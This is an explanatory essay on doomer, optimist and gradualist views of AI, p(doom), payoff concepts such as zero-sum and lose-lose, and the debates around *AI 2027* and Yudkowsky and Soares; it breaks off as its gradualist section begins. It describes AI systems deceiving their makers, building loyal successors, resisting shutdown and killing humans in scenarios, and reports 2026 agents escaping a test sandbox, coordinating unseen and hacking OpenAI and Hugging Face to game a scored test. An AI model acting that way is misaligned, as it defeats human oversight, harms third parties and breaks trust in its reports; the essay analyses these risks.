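# Doomer, optimist and gradualist views of AI's future, and whether its outcomes are neutral, zero-sum or lose-lose

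## What the framings and the payoff terms mean

Doomer, optimist and gradualist are informal names for three families of views about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do to human life. Doomers expect a catastrophe, optimists expect people to end up much better off, and gradualists expect AI to change life slowly, as earlier technologies did. They want different laws for the same machines and companies, partly because they frame the issue differently. A framing is a way of describing an issue that selects what counts as the problem, the cause and the remedy. For example, someone who sees the problem as a machine that nobody can control will want people to stop building it, while someone who sees it as a cure arriving ten years late will want them to hurry.

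The debate also borrows terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. People ask whether the race to build AI is zero-sum, or whether an AI crash would be lose-lose. These terms have exact definitions, unlike the names of the camps. It is easy to confuse the two sets of terms, for example by taking "gradual" to mean "neutral", or "neutral" to mean "zero-sum".

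### The three views and their names

A doomer thinks that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. Doomers mostly have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), co-wrote *AI 2027*, which describes how superintelligent AI could lead to extinction by the mid-2030s. Doomers' proposals range from more safety research to a complete halt.

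An optimist expects advanced AI to make people much better off on the whole. An accelerationist is an optimist who also wants AI built faster and opposes most rules that would slow it. Other optimists can support such rules. NPR's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes accelerationists as hoping for medical advances, higher living standards and machines that take over dangerous work. It also describes a "tech right" that shares their dislike of regulation but cares most about keeping the United States ahead of China.

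The gradualist view holds that AI's effects will arrive continuously over years or decades, giving institutions time to respond. Its best-known label is "AI as a normal technology", and its proponents, according to NPR, reject both utopian and dystopian stories about AI.

The word "doomer" was first used in discussions of oil. By 2008, members of internet forums about oil running out were using it for people who expected society to collapse. Ten years later, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, and the word then spread through arguments about climate change. Because of that history, it still suggests resignation, which does not fit well with people who lobby for treaties and raise money for research.

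Accelerationists picked their own name. "Accelerationism" was already a current in philosophy, associated mainly with the British writer Nick Land. In May 2022 four pseudonymous authors published the earliest known newsletter of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to worry about AI wiping people out. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, and members of the movement took to calling their opponents doomers, or "decels" for decelerationists. When OpenAI's board briefly removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, the British magazine Prospect described the affair as an apparent clash between doomers and accelerationists.

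So only one side chose its own name, and the other got its name from opponents. NPR reports that rival factions use "AI doomers" as a derisive term for effective altruists, and it calls Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton by a milder name, "safetyists". In one online exchange, a participant also rejected the label "optimist", which others had applied because of an estimate of about 5% for the risk. The participant objected that those people were simply much gloomier. At the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, 5% would have counted as pessimistic. When a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed "realists" for critics of both camps, a reader pointed out that the word assumes those critics are right.

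Some people combine the doomer and optimist views. The filmmaker Daniel Roher made a documentary about AI while his wife was expecting a child, and its title describes him as an "apocaloptimist". The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026), in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, recounts that interviewing safety researchers turned Roher into a full doomer, and that he cheered up after his wife pushed him to talk to some optimists.

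The labels fit worst for the heads of AI companies, where they matter most. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a September 2026 article by the news agency AFP that maps the camps, lists Hinton, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as doomers. It also lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, as the camp's best representative inside the industry. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, so he does not obviously count as a doomer if a doomer has to think catastrophe likely. In Roher's film, as yomoyomo retells it, he compares AI to a train that will not stop and will run over anyone who stands in front of it, but in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down.

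AFP's "cautious middle" can mislead for a different reason. AFP groups OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon there by their political positioning. They talk about safety while they keep building, and mostly try to keep regulation light. That doesn't make them gradualists, because a company can avoid attention in Washington and still expect superintelligence within a few years.

### P(doom)

Since 2023, people in the field have often asked each other for their p(doom) instead of using the labels. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The expression seems to go back to a May 2009 comment on LessWrong by the programmer Tim Tyler, who was writing about the end of the world in general. Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected it was because predictions of doom sell.

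Published estimates of the probability of doom run from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio) to above 95% (Yudkowsky). The gap reflects a real disagreement, but the people giving the estimates are often answering different questions. The essay *Disambiguating Doom* separates several possible meanings of the word, including the death of billions of people, human extinction, and the loss of a large part of the future's moral value. If humans survived forever in the care of machines that ignored their wishes, that would be doom in only the last of these senses.

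A person's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome can more than double depending on how the outcome is defined. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about a 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

Unstated conditions make a P(doom) as hard to interpret as unstated definitions do. Bengio's figure in 2023 was about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives a little over 25%, close to his overall figure. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe *given* human-level AI, however, would presumably have been above 50%. Without its definition,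 time frame and conditions, a P(doom) conveys little more than the speaker's general attitude.

### How large, how sudden, how good

The labels run together three questions: how large AI's effects will be, how suddenly they will come, and how good they will be.

Doomers and accelerationists both expect AI to be extremely powerful. The essay *Humanity's Gambit* discusses a complaint from the book *The AI Con* that both camps treat advanced AI as something close to a god and differ only over what it will do. The essay disagrees with the book's dismissal of that possibility. The scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres similarly argue that the two camps share ideological roots. Prospect explains that they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related ideologies, from transhumanism to effective altruism, that people in the AI world widely discuss. Gebru belongs to what NPR calls the AI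 ethics camp, which wants attention on present harms such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the environmental damage from data centres. Someone in that camp can think AI is much less capable than doomers and accelerationists believe, and still think it is bad for the world.

The gradualist view is mainly a claim about how fast AI will change things. It does not settle how large the effects will be after fifty years, let alone whether people will like them, since a slow change can still be enormous or awful. In 2024, for example, Andrew Critch, who founded the Center for Applied Rationality and puts his P(doom) at 85%, publicly debated the podcaster Liron Shapira on whether AI would drive humanity extinct fast or slowly.

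Sorting people into camps can blur these distinctions. AFP puts LeCun with the accelerationists because he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger, but we can't infer from his view of that one risk how quickly or how much he expects AI to change the economy.

"How good" also hides a further question, which is for whom.

### Payoffs to two parties

A and B are two parties, such as two countries, or the owners of AI companies and everybody else. Each party's payoff is how much better or worse off it ends up than it would have been without advanced AI, measured in a common unit such as money. The numbers below are made up.

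| Outcome | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gains exactly what B loses | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Positive-sum, both gain | +6 | +2 | +8 |
| Positive-sum, B loses | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Negative-sum, A gains | +2 | −6 | −4 |
| Lose-lose | −4 | −4 | −8 |

An outcome is positive-sum if the parties' gains and losses add up to more than zero, and negative-sum if they add up to less. A particular party can gain or lose in either case. The row with +9 and −3 satisfies an optimist's claim that AI will make people better off on the whole, even though B loses. An outcome is lose-lose only if every party is worse off. Every lose-lose outcome is therefore negative-sum, but many negative-sum outcomes have a winner. Lose-lose is also easier to check in one respect, because you only need to know whether each party lost, not how much their losses add up to.

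Zero-sum describes a whole situation, and the most common mistake in everyday usage is to apply it to a single outcome. A situation is zero-sum if the parties' gains and losses cancel in *every* outcome they could reach. For two parties with payoffs *a* and *b*, this means *a* + *b* = 0 whatever they do. If A gains 5 and B loses 5, the situation may still not be zero-sum. If they could have reached +6 and +2 instead, it was not, and B has a legitimate complaint about the result.

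A neutral outcome is a future in which people are about as well off as they would have been without advanced AI. "Neutral" describes the level of welfare, while "zero-sum" describes how one party's payoff relates to the other's, and either can hold without the other. The first row of the table is neutral, but if the parties could also have reached the row with +6 and +2, their situation was not zero-sum, because both could have gained.

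For the reverse case, suppose that AI does 20 units of damage to each party whatever happens, and that they then fight over a prize worth 10. If A wins, the payoffs are −10 for A and −20 for B. If B wins, they are −20 and −10, and if they share the prize, −15 each. The sum is always −30, so any gain for one party relative to the even split is an equal loss for the other, and the contest is as purely competitive as chess. Game theorists call this constant-sum and analyse it exactly as they do zero-sum, since subtracting a fixed amount from a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's choices. Yet both parties are far below neutral in every outcome. If AI instead gave each party 20 units of benefit, they would have the same fight while both doing very well.

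The payoffs also depend on what the parties want. In a post that NPR quotes, the Defense Department promised that the United States "will continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Two countries cannot both dominate, so governments that value only dominance have made their situation zero-sum. If they also value curing cancer or staying alive, one side's gain no longer has to equal the other's loss.

### Baselines

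Gains and losses have to be measured against a baseline. The table's baseline is a world without advanced AI. Other baselines are just as common in arguments, and people rarely say which one they mean.

In another invented case, A and B each own 100 today. Without advanced AI, each would own 110 in ten years. With an AI boom that never breaks, A would own 140 and B 130. But the boom does break, and A ends up with 115 and B with 105.

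Compared with today, both have gained, A by 15 and B by 5. Compared with the world without AI, A is up 5 and B is down 5, so the sum is zero. Compared with the same boom without the crash, each is down 25, which is lose-lose. All three comparisons describe the same crash, so the claim that an AI crash would be lose-lose has no definite meaning unless it specifies the baseline.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A central bank deciding whether to prevent a crash should compare the crash with a continued boom. A country asking whether it should have encouraged the boom at all should compare the outcome with a world without AI. Today's level is the easiest baseline to measure but often the least useful, because using it counts ten years of growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of AI.

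Whether a disappointment counts as neutral also depends on the baseline. *Humanity's Gambit* considers the possibility that AI fizzles. In the essay's version, other problems, such as climate change, have grown much worse in the meantime because everyone was busy dreaming of superintelligence. Compared with a world that had never started on AI, this outcome is a loss rather than neutral.

### Three meanings of "crash"

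In talk about AI the word "crash" can refer to three quite different events.

Two rival companies or governments in a race can both refuse to slow down, like drivers heading for each other on a narrow road, and end in a conflict or an accident that either could have avoided by giving way. Game theorists call the pure form of this "chicken". The damage comes from the competitors' choices, so an agreement between them might prevent it.

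AI systems could also cause a disaster without a race. A small example is the incident NPR describes from the summer of 2026, in which swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. The most extreme example is the extinction that doomers fear, which would be lose-lose against every baseline mentioned so far if it happened to both A and B.

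A market crash is a steep fall in AI company valuations and investment. The AI systems themselves keep working, and the first losses fall on shareholders and lenders. A crash can happen because AI turns out less capable than investors had hoped, which is close to the opposite of what doomers fear, since a system that cannot earn back the cost of its data centre is unlikely to be able to take over the world. But a market crash could also accompany an AI disaster, because a bad enough disaster would presumably frighten investors.

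## The case for catastrophe and the case for abundance

The fullest popular statement of the doomer view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They mean the title literally, provided that the superintelligence is built with methods and knowledge anything like today's. They do not think current chatbots are about to kill anyone, and they allow that people might one day find a way to build a superintelligence safely.

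Many people who share their fear would argue for it differently, which frustrates critics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. The book comes closest to being such a text. It has three main premises: training does not give engineers precise control over an AI's goals, a far more capable system can achieve its goals despite human opposition, and the first failure may be irreversible.

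### Goals, power and one attempt

Engineers train a modern AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, let it produce an output, and nudge the numbers in whatever direction would have made the output score better. After enough repetitions the program scores well, but the engineers can't tell from the numbers why. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. The engineers score only behaviour during training, and many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour as long as conditions match those in training.

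Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is the human taste for sugar. Our ancestors survived better if they liked sweet food, because it was usually high in calories. Sucralose, which humans invented much later, tastes sweet but provides almost no calories. Similarly, they argue, an AI trained to please its users may pursue something that merely accompanied user satisfaction during training, and it will abandon the users once it has a better way of getting that thing. By saying that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers towards it, as a chess program steers towards checkmate, so their argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

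One weakness of the analogy is that engineers can inspect unfinished AI systems, test them in strange situations and correct them, whereas evolution could do none of this with humans. How well engineers do it is an empirical question, and even worried researchers disagree about the answer. Alex Turner, who recently resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, shares many of the doomers' concerns but thinks technical work on controlling AI is going better than expected. Shapira reports Turner's view in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* but disagrees with him.

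A chess analogy also illustrates the premise about power. A beginner playing the best chess program cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be the beginner against a smarter AI. They tell one detailed story of how an AI might win, but they regard its details as guesses, since a smarter opponent would presumably find something better. In their argument, the AI would act against people because they use land and energy that could serve its goals, and because they might switch it off or build a rival to it, not because it hates them.

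*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finds the book strongest on the claim that a superintelligence could kill us. The reviewer wishes they had spelled out and defended several other assumptions, but cannot call those assumptions fatally flawed.

The last premise is that the makers of a superintelligence could not learn from a fatal mistake the way engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which its makers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, its makers can fix whatever goes wrong. Once it is strong enough, they need to have got it right already, having practised only on weaker systems.

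Without this premise, the rest of the argument leads to something less than extinction. If engineers cannot control an AI's goals but can always recover from the damage, we would expect a series of accidents, some of them terrible, each followed by repairs.

That is one reason critics attack the argument's length as well as its parts. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quotes the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complaining that people who fear extinction lay out a chain of abstract reasoning and throw in one dubious assumption after another. An argument does get weaker with each uncertain premise it adds. Someone who gives each of three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 51%. With six such premises, it would be about 26%.

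But not every case for doom is a simple chain. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, claims that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems (that is, to give them goals that match ours), and that even a world of aligned systems would settle into something lethal. On his account success at alignment doesn't save us, so there are two roads to the same place. Write *s* for the chance that godlike AI comes soon, *m* for the chance that it is misaligned, and *e* for the chance that an aligned one still leads to disaster. The chance of doom is then

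*s* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *e*).

If *s* is 80% and the other two are each 50%, this gives 60%, compared with 40% if misalignment were the only danger. Pinker's objection still applies to *s*, which both routes share, but adding a premise can raise the total probability as well as lower it.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander (a blogger and psychiatrist) and three co-authors published it in April 2025 through their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which decides to automate its own research first.

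OpenBrain's early AI agents are clumsy but useful to programmers. By 2026 they speed up the company's research by about half, and the company uses each generation to build the next. China steals one of the models in early 2027. A month or so later OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than the company's human researchers. Hundreds of thousands of copies run at many times human speed. The staff can no longer follow the work, then find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Somebody leaks this to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

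In the "race" ending, they keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor behaves so well and makes everyone so rich that governments hand over more and more to it. American and Chinese AIs then strike a deal and replace themselves with a joint system called Consensus-1. In the passage Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans in its way, and kills them in mid-2030 with biological weapons and drones.

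In the "slowdown" ending, the committee cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from one another, and investigators confirm the deception. The company shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model, brings in outside researchers and builds new systems that reason in plain English so that people can check them. These also grow into a superintelligence, but it does what the committee intends. It reaches a settlement with China, and people get cures, wealth and eventually space travel. AI 2027 says this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions and does not offer it as a plan.

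The race ending of *AI 2027* also includes abundance. Most diseases are cured, poverty ends and the Dow Jones index reaches one million before the killing begins. Because the good years come first in both endings, an AI cure for cancer in the next few years would be excellent news but would not count against the scenario. This also makes the scenario hard to test, since anyone living through those years would have trouble telling which ending they were in.

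The dates are easier to check. As Pinker notes, 2027 was the authors' most likely year when they published, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but it is still probably wrong.

The whole story depends on AI that can improve AI. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, objects that people who worry about what a superintelligence would do skip the question of how anyone would build one. He writes that he will worry about paddocks for a tyrannosaurus once someone shows that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. His evidence, that the best coding models struggled to get beyond basic demonstrations, is now out of date. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a large and growing share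 of programmers now supervise agents that do the programming. Newport's question still applies in a narrower form, because an AI that writes most of a laboratory's code may not be able to decide what the laboratory should try next.

### What AI would speed up, and what delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made the optimists' case in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June, he starts by claiming that intelligence has improved almost everything people care about, from medicine to art, and that AI would give everyone much more of it. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist, doctor and official would have a brilliant assistant. He expects rising productivity to raise wages and create new kinds of work, but he gives no dates or rates for any of this.

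Andreessen also expects competition to push AI into everybody's hands rather than leave it with a few rich owners, because the owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. Smartphones spread this way. The argument is weaker for technology that its owner gains more by keeping, such as an AI that is unusually good at trading shares.

Andreessen thinks the fear that AI will cause human extinction is a category error. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it has no more reason to kill us than a toaster has. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that a machine has no evolved instincts, but their argument is about what a machine does to achieve the goals it acquired in training, which the toaster comparison does not address.

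In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen argues that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Many accelerationists hold some version of this view, which implies that the doomers' caution would itself kill people.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei put numbers on the hope a year later in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Its progress would still be limited because cells take time to grow, clinical trials need patients, some data do not exist yet, some problems are chaotic, and people pass laws and refuse treatments. He therefore expects biology to advance about ten times faster, making 50 to 100 years of progress within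 5 to 10 years of the AI's arrival. He expects that progress to include preventing or curing nearly all natural infectious diseases, reducing cancer by 95% or more, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

Amodei is less sure that the benefits will reach everyone. He describes a dream scenario in which poor countries grow by 20% a year, but says he is more confident in AI's ability to invent things than in its ability to fix inequality. The abundance he describes could therefore be positive-sum even if some people received very little of it.

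A cruder optimism is common in business commentary. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, announces the most magical period in human history and argues that people who predict disaster have something to sell. The same could be said of Messer, who co-founded a technology company, but a motive doesn't show whether either side's claim is true. His better evidence is that US unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026, years after commentators began predicting that AI would replace workers en masse. This counts against that forecast but has no bearing on extinction. It also does little to support his prediction of a magical age, because it suggests that AI has hardly changed the economy.

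### Hoping and fearing at once

Amodei belongs in both camps. Even in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says that the risks are the main thing standing between humanity and a good future, and that he spends most of his time on them. Shapira notes in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift* that Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came with a caveat about China and support for chip controls.

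Hope for AI's cures and fear of its dangers are consistent, because both would come from AI as capable as a country of geniuses. The more plausible someone finds such AI, the more reason they have to expect both. The hope and the fear conflict only over timing, since every year spent on safety is also a year without the cures.

Simple arithmetic can illustrate that conflict. Suppose powerful AI would save 20 million lives a year, a made-up figure equal to about a third of the world's annual deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 400 times as many. So the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 400, or a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born would accept the delay for an even smaller reduction.

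The threshold looks low, so "delay costs lives" doesn't settle the matter by itself. But the calculation doesn't show that delay is right, either. If careful companies stop for a year and careless ones catch up, the risk might not fall at all, and might rise. Andreessen can also reject the case for delay by insisting that the risk is practically nil, which would leave nothing for a delay to reduce. Either way, his argument has to account for the size of the risk as well as the patients harmed by waiting.

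### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker attacks an idea that doomers and accelerationists share, that intelligence is a sort of substance that a machine could have far more of than we do. In September 2026 Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous. Alexander soon replied with a long letter, and Pinker answered with a longer one in November.

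Alexander quotes Pinker's main argument in full before answering it. Pinker says doomers treat intelligence as a single scale of power that runs from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He adds that any such system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

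Alexander replies that he needs nothing so philosophical. He writes that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He adds that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models show it too. In a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that Alexander cites, a single factor accounts for about 80% of the differences in models' test scores.

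This is good evidence that abilities have risen together, but weaker evidence that they reflect a single underlying ability. Developers have improved nearly all models in the same way, with more computing power and more data, and that alone could improve unrelated skills at once, just as getting older increases both shoe size and vocabulary in children. We also cannot use a factor that describes today's models to predict where the improvement will stop.

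Alexander has an answer to this problem, however. He describes current AI as "spiky", far above people at some tasks and below them at others. If every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level, and it will no longer matter whether they are one ability or fifty. He illustrates this with a 2017 joke paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that machines can never be larger than humans. They reason that size has many dimensions, since a snake is long but not tall, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

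How much this helps the doomer case depends on the kind of scale used to measure intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it, and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that models have climbed from preschool to high school level and will keep climbing in a straight line. Both claims require a scale with equal steps, like a ruler. Alexander's cruise ship analogy only requires an ordering, in which we can tell bigger from smaller. He can therefore reasonably say that machines will probably pass us, but he can't use the analogy to work out when or by how far, and *AI 2027* depends on both.

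Alexander quotes remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which Pinker doubted that language models would get much better, each made shortly before they did. In his September letter, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated both the models and the recklessness with which companies would release them, according to the Chinese news site ITHome. His wrong guesses about where AI would stall make his next such guess less credible, but they don't show that there is no ceiling. One challenger at Shapira's live debate compared intelligence to the smoothness of a polished ball, suggesting that people may already be fairly smooth, with only a few grades left to go. The challenger also suggested that a godlike AI might need more electricity than the Earth has. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on 20 watts, which is a decent answer to the electricity objection but doesn't address whether intelligence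 has a ceiling.

The other half of Pinker's argument, that knowledge requires observation, holds up better. Nobody can work out by intelligence alone what a new drug will do to the liver in ten years' time. The existence of a general factor of intelligence doesn't rebut this, and Amodei more or less accepts it, which is why he expects only a tenfold speed-up from millions of geniuses. If the need for observation limits how fast a machine can discover cures, it also limits how fast a machine can discover weapons, though less so, because weapons don't have to pass safety trials.

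A machine smarter than us in every way would still have to turn its intelligence into power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the popular comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison depicts helplessness without showing which abilities would cause it, or how those abilities would become power over people who resist. Richard Hanania, in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, connects the dispute to his view that intelligence has diminishing returns. If he is right, the gap between a genius and a superintelligence may matter less than the gap between a gorilla and a human. Neither side has a way to measure those returns yet.

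Despite the insults, Alexander and Pinker have fairly similar views on what to do about AI. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) notes that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated, but neither wants a ban. Pinker takes seriously the dangers of biological terrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He can do so without believing in superintelligence, because an AI that is good only at designing viruses would still be dangerous.

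### Assumptions in the academic literature

Scholars have also written about AI and extinction in journals, though books and scenarios with drones attract most of the attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 results. After removing duplicates and irrelevant articles, they read 81 peer-reviewed papers to identify what each took for granted. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of when disaster would strike, and frequent descriptions of AI as if it were a person.

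Some of the examples are embarrassing. In one paper, AI develops motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Another divides history into the time before and after machines become conscious, although it says nobody knows whether they can. The reviewers also found few papers on infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, although any real AI depends on chips, electricity and permission to use them.

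Some of these criticisms of the doomer case hold, but others don't. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require a conscious machine, and *AI 2027* discusses chips, factories and government committees at length. Neither work was among the 81 reviewed, because both appeared after the search. The review also deliberately excluded books and blogs, where most of the argument about extinction takes place. Bareis and colleagues are also sometimes careless about who believes what. They say Andreessen's political connections helped move fears of extinction to the centre of US policy, but he has spent years ridiculing those fears.

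Their question about what a scenario assumes is still the right one, and it also applies to abundance. When Andreessen predicts a patient tutor for every child, he assumes that every child has electricity, a device and a parent who will allow the tutor.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Much of the dispute was hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skills and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. As Singal recounts, they found ways to communicate and coordinate that the company had never anticipated, and they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The company later held back its newest model over safety concerns.

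There have been other events like it. Shapira lists several reports, including the testimony about incidents with AI agents given to the US Senate at the end of September by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

The attack fits the premise about goals fairly well. OpenAI gave the agents a scored test to measure their skill. The podcast host Yascha Mounk says in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that they broke out of their closed test environment to search the internet for solutions and hints. A high score normally goes with an honest demonstration of skill, but here the two separated, much as sweetness and calories did. The attack is also strong evidence against Andreessen's picture of software that people simply control. The agents did not need hatred or a survival instinct to break into another company.

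An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut in a test may have no goal that lasts beyond the test. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that pursues its own goals for years and hides this from its makers. In the Hugging Face attack, agents worked together and got past barriers, as such a system would have to do, but the attack doesn't show that they sought power for its own sake.

The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan told Mounk that it is conceivable that AI could wipe out humanity, but he puts the danger on a par with an alien landing and blames films for the idea's popularity. He is not a sceptic about the technology and has argued that we may already have something like general intelligence. Still, his comparison seems too quick. The incident in which a group of AI agents coordinated a break-in ought to raise one's estimate of the danger at least a little, and there is no similar evidence about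 aliens. But one can be very worried about such incidents, as Pinker is about unconstrained agents, without thinking that they lead to extinction.

People recovered from this failure, although the theory warns that the first one may be irreversible. They noticed it, contained the agents and changed their plans. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people recovered only because the agents were still too weak to stop them, and they may well be right. But if surviving a disaster only proves that the AI was weak, then no number of such disasters can count against the theory, and the complaint in Barnett and colleagues' title starts to look fair.

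A single summer of incidents is not enough to show whether control can keep up with ability. Developers repair whatever failed after each incident, and tracking whether those repairs keep working as agents get more capable would be more informative. If they do, this will be evidence that control can keep up. Evidence for the doomers will be each new generation getting around the barriers that stopped the last one, which would be visible before anyone has died.

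### All or nothing

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes the familiar complaint that boosters and doomers both proclaim AI's great power. But a technology can be very powerful without leading to either paradise or extinction. Nuclear weapons can destroy whole countries, yet the world has had neither a nuclear war nor lasting peace since 1945. Boosters and doomers each need a further assumption, beyond AI's power, to conclude that the future is all-or-nothing.

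Doomers also assume that failure is irreversible. If the first serious failure is also the last, then failure can't be partial, and a superintelligence can't be 90% under control. Their argument also requires an AI so far ahead that neither people nor other AIs can check it, with goals that leave no room for us. If failures are instead small enough for people to survive, there is a range of possible outcomes between the Hugging Face case and the end of the world.

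Accelerationists also assume that a lack of intelligence is what holds back almost everything else. If that is why people still die of cancer, live in poverty and fight wars, then a machine that supplies unlimited intelligence will solve all three problems. But AI will solve only some problems, and leave others roughly where they were, if the obstacle is sometimes slow clinical trials, a shortage of land or neighbours who vote against new housing. Amodei lists obstacles of this kind, which geniuses cannot hurry, so the abundance he predicts is a matter of degree, while Andreessen's is not. Andreessen also has to assume that people stay in control throughout.

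The speed of AI progress matters to both sides. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on one committee's decision in the autumn of a single year, because AI improves faster than anyone can react. If the committee had thirty years instead of a few months, it could correct a wrong choice. People who hold the "AI as a normal technology" view expect that sort of time. *On different worldviews*, a blog post that sympathises with them, traces the disagreement to whether one sees AI as the central change or as one big change among many.

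Considering only extinction and shared abundance also hides conflicts between people. Extinction is lose-lose and shared abundance benefits everyone, so A and B have the same interests in both cases. This leaves out futures in which A gains 9 and B loses 3. Even in the happy ending of *AI 2027*, where humanity survives and grows rich, a committee of about ten people decides what the superintelligence does.

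## The case for gradual change, and whether gradual means neutral

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most detailed case for the gradualist view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It happened to appear two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They also argue that people can stay in control of advanced AI without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

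### Why AI might spread slowly

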